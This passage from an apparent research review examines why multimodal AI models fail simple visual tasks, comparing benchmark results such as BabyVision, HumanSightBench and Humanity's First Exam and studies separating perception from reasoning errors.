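ARC Prize gave 2025 paper awards to several of these systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is a network with about 7 million weights that repeatedly revises a draft answer and a separate internal state. It learned from puzzles rather than text, and solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, uses no pretraining or outside data. It trains a new network on each puzzle alone and looks for the shortest description that reproduces the examples. It solved between 20 and 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and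 about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

These scores are well above what guessing would give, since a random grid almost never matches the answer. A network can therefore find some abstract rules from a few examples without training on text. The designers helped by building in a preference for short descriptions, which is a strong inductive bias, and a grid of coloured squares is far tidier than a photograph. These systems still score far below both people and the large language models. That gap is consistent with the narrower claim but doesn't establish it, since the small systems also had far fewer weights and far less training. A fair test would train a network of GPT-6's size on a comparable amount of data containing no human language. The human scores don't provide that test either, because the adults who solved the puzzles had learned from other people's words since infancy.

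## Current systems on simple visual tasks

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, the model that had written the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, on a simple visual task. The model was shown a picture full of coloured rings and asked how many were exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer was 106, but in three tries the model answered 56, 78 and 121.

Some researchers now describe AI systems as strong at abstract reasoning and weak at seeing, which reverses the old view of neural networks. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks of visual questions that most people find easy.

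### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles of 22 types, which they based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Solvers have to follow a line through a tangle, match an object to its shadow, count stacked blocks, or work out which cube a flat pattern folds into. The puzzles need little reading and almost no general knowledge. Two experts independently checked that each one had a clear answer.

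Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1 percent right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7 percent over three tries at each puzzle, while GPT-5.2 averaged 34.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2 percent. The table gives the percentages for some of the types.

| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Logic patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
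| Count clusters | 88.9 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Count 3D blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Find the same | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |

There are only about 18 puzzles of each type on average, so a single puzzle is worth five or six points. Even so, scores vary widely between types. Gemini 3 Pro did best on one type of line puzzle and worst on another.

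Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 or 12 from one school. Most models scored below the average 3-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the average 6-year-old, a difference of about four puzzles.

All the models in the study date from January 2026 or earlier, and results on the next two benchmarks suggest that models have improved a great deal since.

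### Two benchmarks built from models' mistakes

HumanSightBench, from November 2026, has 2,876 questions covering 21 visual abilities. Each question had to be clear, have a single answer, and be impossible to answer from the text alone. Three adults also had to answer it correctly within 60 seconds. Su and colleagues then removed questions that models could already answer reliably.

Each model had three tries at a question and got credit if any one was right. Even with this generous scoring, the best of the eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6 percent of the questions. Qwen-3.8-Max came second with 63.9 percent, and the weakest model solved 24.0 percent. Counting was by far the hardest ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5 percent of the 131 counting questions, and no other model did better.

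Some of the counting questions may not be very easy for people either. The rules called for removing or simplifying any question that needed extensive manual counting, but the ring question remained. A person would have to find and count nearly two matching rings every second to answer it in a minute.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out only a few months before GPT-6 Astra, solved 37.2 percent of the questions. The two models received the pictures at the same resolution, so their scores are fairly comparable. From Sol to Astra, the score rose from 28 to 84 percent on tracing lines, from 25 to 69 percent on recognising contours, and from 11 to 27.5 percent on counting.

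Humanity's First Exam, also from November 2026, mixes visual questions with text. One picture question involves counting the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them, and another involves naming the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in May to July 2026 and kept only those that at least one model on a small panel got wrong at least once in four tries. At least three of four people had to answer the original question in each family correctly. After further checks for ambiguity, 136 of the 315 families remained.

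The five best models rarely fail even on these questions. To interpret the finding that 73 percent of the 18 models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, we need to know how many of the questions had pictures. There were 316 out of 544, or 58 percent. If pictures had made no difference, they would have accounted for about 58 percent of the errors. Instead, a question with a picture produced about twice as many wrong answers as a question without one. (The true ratio is probably a bit higher, since some of the remaining 27 percent of errors were also on questions with pictures.)

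The 73 percent figure mostly reflects weaker models, however. The two worst models produced a third of all the wrong answers, and the five best produced 9 percent. The scores by category are more informative about the leading systems. Each score is the percentage chance that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each.

| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
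|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the panel that helped choose the questions, which puts it at a disadvantage. The other four models came out later. Vision is the weakest category for every model except GPT-6.2 Astra, whose vision score is slightly above its score for reasoning and language. This result shows that such systems need not have a large visual weakness, though a comparison based on 51 families of vision questions and 18 of reasoning questions doesn't show that the model sees better than it reasons. HumanSightBench tested GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra, so its counting scores may already be out of date.

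### How screening changes the scores

Suppose a model misses 20 of 1,000 naming questions and 200 of 1,000 counting questions. If a researcher builds a test from only the 220 questions it missed, the model scores zero on both naming and counting. Its error rate was ten times as high on counting, but the only remaining sign of this is that the test has more counting questions.

A different model would score above zero, because its mistakes wouldn't be exactly the same. But it would still score far lower than on the original 2,000 questions, and the comparison between naming and counting would remain distorted. Neither HumanSightBench nor Humanity's First Exam can therefore measure how well models see in general, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6 percent doesn't mean that it misreads a third of what it is shown.

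The problem is worse for HumanSightBench, because Su and colleagues don't report which models they used for screening, how reliably a model had to solve a question before they removed it, or how many questions they removed. Humanity's First Exam required only that one model fail a question at least once in four tries, and 16 of the 18 models it tested came out after the questions were finished. It also screened its text questions the same way as its picture questions, which makes comparing scores on the two somewhat fairer.

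Both benchmarks also selected questions that people answered correctly, which almost guaranteed a gap between people and models. Someone could use the same method to make people look incapable of arithmetic, by collecting long multiplications that models get right and people get wrong.

BabyVision did not select puzzles in this way, so its 44-point gap is better evidence of a real difference. But Chen and colleagues chose which types of puzzle to include after noticing that models were bad at basic visual tasks.

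### The inverted profile

Chen and colleagues say that current models have an "inverted profile of competence". The models do well on tests that require a university education and badly on tests that a young child can pass.

Kelly and colleagues offer the most direct support. People were least accurate on questions about maths and algorithms, at 76 percent, and most accurate on vision, at 84 percent. The models scored 98 percent on maths and algorithms and 83 percent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the categories that people found easier tended to be harder for models.

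These percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The kinds of mistakes people make also affect that order. They worked without calculators, and nearly all their errors were slips. For instance, when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one because they were careless, not because they found the task conceptually difficult.

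"Perception" means different things in the old argument and the new one. The old argument was about recognising faces, spoken words and handwritten digits. BabyVision has almost no tasks of this kind. In its puzzles, the solver must work out where a line leads, which two figures match, or how many blocks are in a pile, and each of these requires relating parts of the picture. By 2015, convolutional networks could name objects in photographs with few errors, and nothing in BabyVision suggests that newer models have lost that ability.

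How easy a task is for people isn't a good measure of its simplicity either. A 3-year-old has spent three years tracking objects and reaching for them, with a visual system that evolved over a very long time. Following a line through a tangle may feel effortless to people because of that practice and evolution. So the models of early 2026 did have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses compared with people, but the results don't show that networks have become good at abstraction and bad at perception in the original sense.

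### Replacing one ability at a time

Several research groups have tried to determine whether systems get questions about pictures wrong because they misread the picture or because they reason badly about it. They give a system outside help with either seeing or reasoning and check whether its answers improve.

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their version PARA. They start with the questions a model gets wrong. In one test, a stronger model writes a detailed description of the picture without seeing the question, and the original model tries again with that description. In the other, the original model writes the description and the stronger model does the reasoning. If a model failed 100 questions, and the better description fixed 40 while the better reasoner fixed 30, its perceptual headroom would be 40 percent and its reasoning headroom 30 percent. The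 two can overlap, because some questions might be fixed either way.

They applied this to four openly available models on 17 benchmarks. On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, all four had more to gain from better perception. On MMMU, which consists of university-level questions, they generally had more to gain from better reasoning. On MME, the two Qwen models had more to gain from better reasoning and Gemma 3 from better perception, while Llama 4 Scout had about as much to gain from either.

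The procedure slightly favours perception. A model gets two chances to benefit from the better description, one with the original picture and one without, and success on either counts. The reasoning test gives it only one chance and excludes questions that the stronger model couldn't answer from the picture itself.

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) instead used descriptions written by people. They gave five models physics and geometry problems, first with the diagram and then with a correct description of it. For the problems each model failed with the diagram, the table shows the percentage it solved with the description.

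| Model | Physics | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 33 |

In physics, most of the models still failed when given a correct description of the diagram, so their reasoning was the main obstacle. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five at physics. A good description helps only a model that can do the rest of the problem. In geometry, correct descriptions let the models solve between a third and more than half of the problems they had failed. Jaiswal and colleagues count identifying the physical or geometrical principle in a diagram as part of perception, so their descriptions may also have supplied some of the reasoning.

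Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, added a third possibility, that a model perceives something correctly but doesn't use it. They tested two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, on pictures altered to contradict common knowledge, such as a pig with an extra leg. The models counted correctly in about 4 to 11 percent of cases, depending on the settings. When a sentence stating the number replaced the picture, they were almost always right. That second result is weak evidence about reasoning, since the models only had to copy the number.

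Ding and colleagues also asked the models to draw a box around each leg. At the higher of two resolutions, Qwen drew the right number of boxes for 44 percent of the questions but gave the right count for only 8 percent. Its boxes often reflected the alteration while its answer stayed the same. When the researchers put Qwen's boxes before the question, its accuracy rose from 8 to 30 percent. InternVL did not benefit, because its boxes were usually wrong.

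*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) separated seeing from finding a rule. A model sees one example of an invented kind of animal and several animals that don't belong to it, then has to decide whether new animals belong. If the example is a cat-shaped animal with scales and stripes, and a dog-shaped animal with the same scales and stripes doesn't belong, then neither the scales nor the stripes can define the kind.

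Ogata and colleagues tested 16 open models with increasing amounts of help. The table shows the results for four of them, and guessing would score 50.

| Model | Pictures | Its own description | Correct description | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.9 | 71.4 | 77.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 61.0 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.1 | 71.9 | 84.9 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 61.7 | 68.1 | 95.9 | 100 |

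Thirteen of the 16 models scored 100 percent once they had the rule, but many of them could not find the rule even with a correct list of every animal's features. Gemma 4 12B was barely above chance in that condition, whereas InternVL3.5 38B could find the rule from a correct description but described the animals badly. Averaging the models' scores would hide both problems.

GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 89 and 90 percent from the pictures, but Ogata and colleagues didn't test them with the other kinds of help. Both models had been told that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the kind, a hint that works as an inductive bias supplied by the researchers. Without it, they scored 71 and 75 percent. Some of those errors may be reasonable, because "cat-shaped and striped" also fits the examples if more than one feature can matter.

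### Where the studies disagree

Studies disagree most sharply about geometry. Jaiswal and colleagues report that correct descriptions of the diagrams raised average accuracy on one set of geometry problems from 47 to 73 percent, which suggests that misread diagrams are the main problem. Ding and colleagues' results point to reasoning instead. On another set, they found that Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 54 to 73 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only two points when it received the diagrams in more detail. When it was already writing out its reasoning, replacing the diagrams with text added only about three points.

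The problems probably explain part of the difference. Jaiswal and colleagues also used olympiad geometry problems, where correct descriptions made almost no difference (32.1 percent with the diagram and 32.4 percent with the description). A clearer diagram doesn't help someone who can't work out the proof. The models also differ, since Jaiswal and colleagues tested an older generation.

Even within the Qwen family, different versions had different weaknesses: reasoning in physics, perception in geometry, detail in pictures with small objects, and, in pictures of altered animals, using what they had seen. The bottleneck therefore depends on both the model and the task, as Yang and colleagues also conclude from PARA. None of these studies broke down the errors of the best commercial systems of late 2026 by cause.

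### Lost detail and reasoning in words

One explanation for the visual errors is that detail is lost when the picture is turned into a limited number of vectors. Ding and colleagues tested this by raising the limit for Qwen3-VL-8B from 256 vectors to between 1,024 and 2,560. Accuracy on questions about small objects in large pictures rose from 59 to 83 percent. Having the model write out its reasoning made no difference. Lost detail therefore accounts for a large share of the errors on this kind of question.

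It explains much less about the altered animals, where the same change raised accuracy from 4 to 8 percent. It also can't fully explain the counting errors. GPT-6 Astra received the HumanSightBench pictures at their original resolution and still got most of the counts wrong, although its image encoder may have shrunk the pictures.

Chen and colleagues favour another explanation, that models have to turn what they see into words before they can reason about it. The exact curve of an edge or the path of a line is hard to describe. A person would trace a line through a tangle by eye or with a finger. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 Pro instead described the route step by step, switched to the wrong line at a crossing and ended up in the wrong place.

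If words were the main obstacle, systems that can draw their answers should do better. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on 280 adapted puzzles. The best was right 18.3 percent of the time, and none solved a maze. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because these are different systems doing a different task.

Two other findings count against it. The four models in the PARA study scored only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower on average when they answered from their own written descriptions instead of the pictures, though a description can capture an exam question more fully than a maze. GPT-6 Astra, which also answers in words, solved three times as many line-tracing questions as GPT-5.6 Sol.

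Longer reasoning helps little with seeing. On Humanity's First Exam, higher reasoning-effort settings raised scores by an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction but only 1.9 points on counting objects. Both explanations predict this, since extra reasoning can't recover a detail that the vectors have lost or that words can't express.

### Too little practice at seeing

Models may also be bad at these tasks because they have had little relevant training. People who write captions usually mention a flock of birds without counting the birds, and hardly anyone publishes a description of how they followed a line through a tangle. By contrast, the internet has a lot of worked mathematics.

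The rapid gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could have come from better training, but OpenAI could also have changed the model's design. As Su and colleagues point out, only a training experiment could show whether more data would close a particular gap.

In the PARA study, reinforcement learning improved models less on benchmarks where perception was holding them back than on those where reasoning was. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a model that misreads a diagram and then reasons well gets the same feedback as one that reads it correctly and reasons badly. The network that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained only on the parity of sloping lines had the same problem.

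Yang and colleagues then changed the feedback. The model made several attempts at each question, and they trained it to attend in its weaker attempts to the same parts of the picture as in its best one. This improved results for two sizes of model on seven benchmarks. Since the pictures were the same as before, this suggests that the models had needed feedback about where to look, rather than just more pictures.

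### Naming and counting

If the last explanation is right, part of the old argument would still hold. Networks may be good at recognising things but bad at relating them, in pictures as elsewhere. Naming an object would then be easy for them, and counting, which requires relating the parts of a scene, would be hard. The scores on HumanSightBench seem at first to fit this pattern.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
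|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 10 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Colour perception | 156 | 65.4 | 69.2 |
| Character recognition | 484 | 53.9 | 66.9 |
| Text content recognition | 137 | 45.3 | 42.3 |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Orientation and viewpoint | 108 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 |

The 90 percent score for basic recognition comes from only ten questions, so its contrast with the 27.5 percent for counting is less decisive than it looks. With nine out of ten right, the model's true rate on such questions could plausibly be as low as 56 percent. There may be so few questions because models could already solve the rest, which would support the explanation, but Su and colleagues don't give the numbers. GPT-6 Astra solved 76 percent of a second group of 100 questions, which is also called basic recognition but tests fine distinctions.

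The larger groups don't show a clear pattern. Judging colours, reading characters and reading text seem to require little comparison between parts of a scene, and GPT-6 Astra solved about 55 percent of the 777 questions on these tasks. It solved about 68 percent of the 197 questions on tracing lines, recognising mirror images and working out orientations, which require a good deal of comparison. The model is weak at counting, but that is hard to attribute to relations in general, because the other relational tasks don't show the same weakness. Screening may have distorted all these figures, since the reading questions that remain are presumably the ones with strange lettering or misspelt words.

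The other two benchmarks don't support a simple division between perception and reasoning either. On Humanity's First Exam, the category closest to recognising handwritten digits is reading text in pictures, and it was among the models' worst, along with counting. In BabyVision, which didn't screen out the easy puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 percent on counting clusters and 21 percent on counting stacked blocks, where some blocks are hidden behind others and the solver has to infer them.

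Counting is also harder than naming because small errors add up. Suppose a model notices each object 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, and never counts anything twice. It will name a single object correctly 97 percent of the time, but it will get the exact count of 20 objects only 54 percent of the time, and of 106 objects only 4 percent of the time. The gap can therefore arise without any difficulty with relations. Kelly and colleagues found that 173 of 303 failures at counting were near misses, which is roughly what one would expect from such errors. The answers of 56 and 121 to the ring question are too far from 106 to fit this pattern.

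Neural networks don't seem to have difficulty with relations in text. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on the maths and algorithms questions, which include sorting lists and editing strings by rule, and most of which have no pictures. A sentence or a list is already divided into separate items, whereas the model has to divide a picture itself. Minsky made much the same point about objects in crowded scenes. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower explanation, that networks find relations hard when the input doesn't already mark the things to be related.

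Even that version doesn't cover cases where recognition itself causes the mistake. In one example from Su and colleagues, a comic-strip bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto", which GPT-6 Astra and three other models read as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. Seeing the altered animals also prompted wrong answers. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual number of legs or other parts for 76 percent of the pictures, but for only 17 percent of the same questions without a picture.
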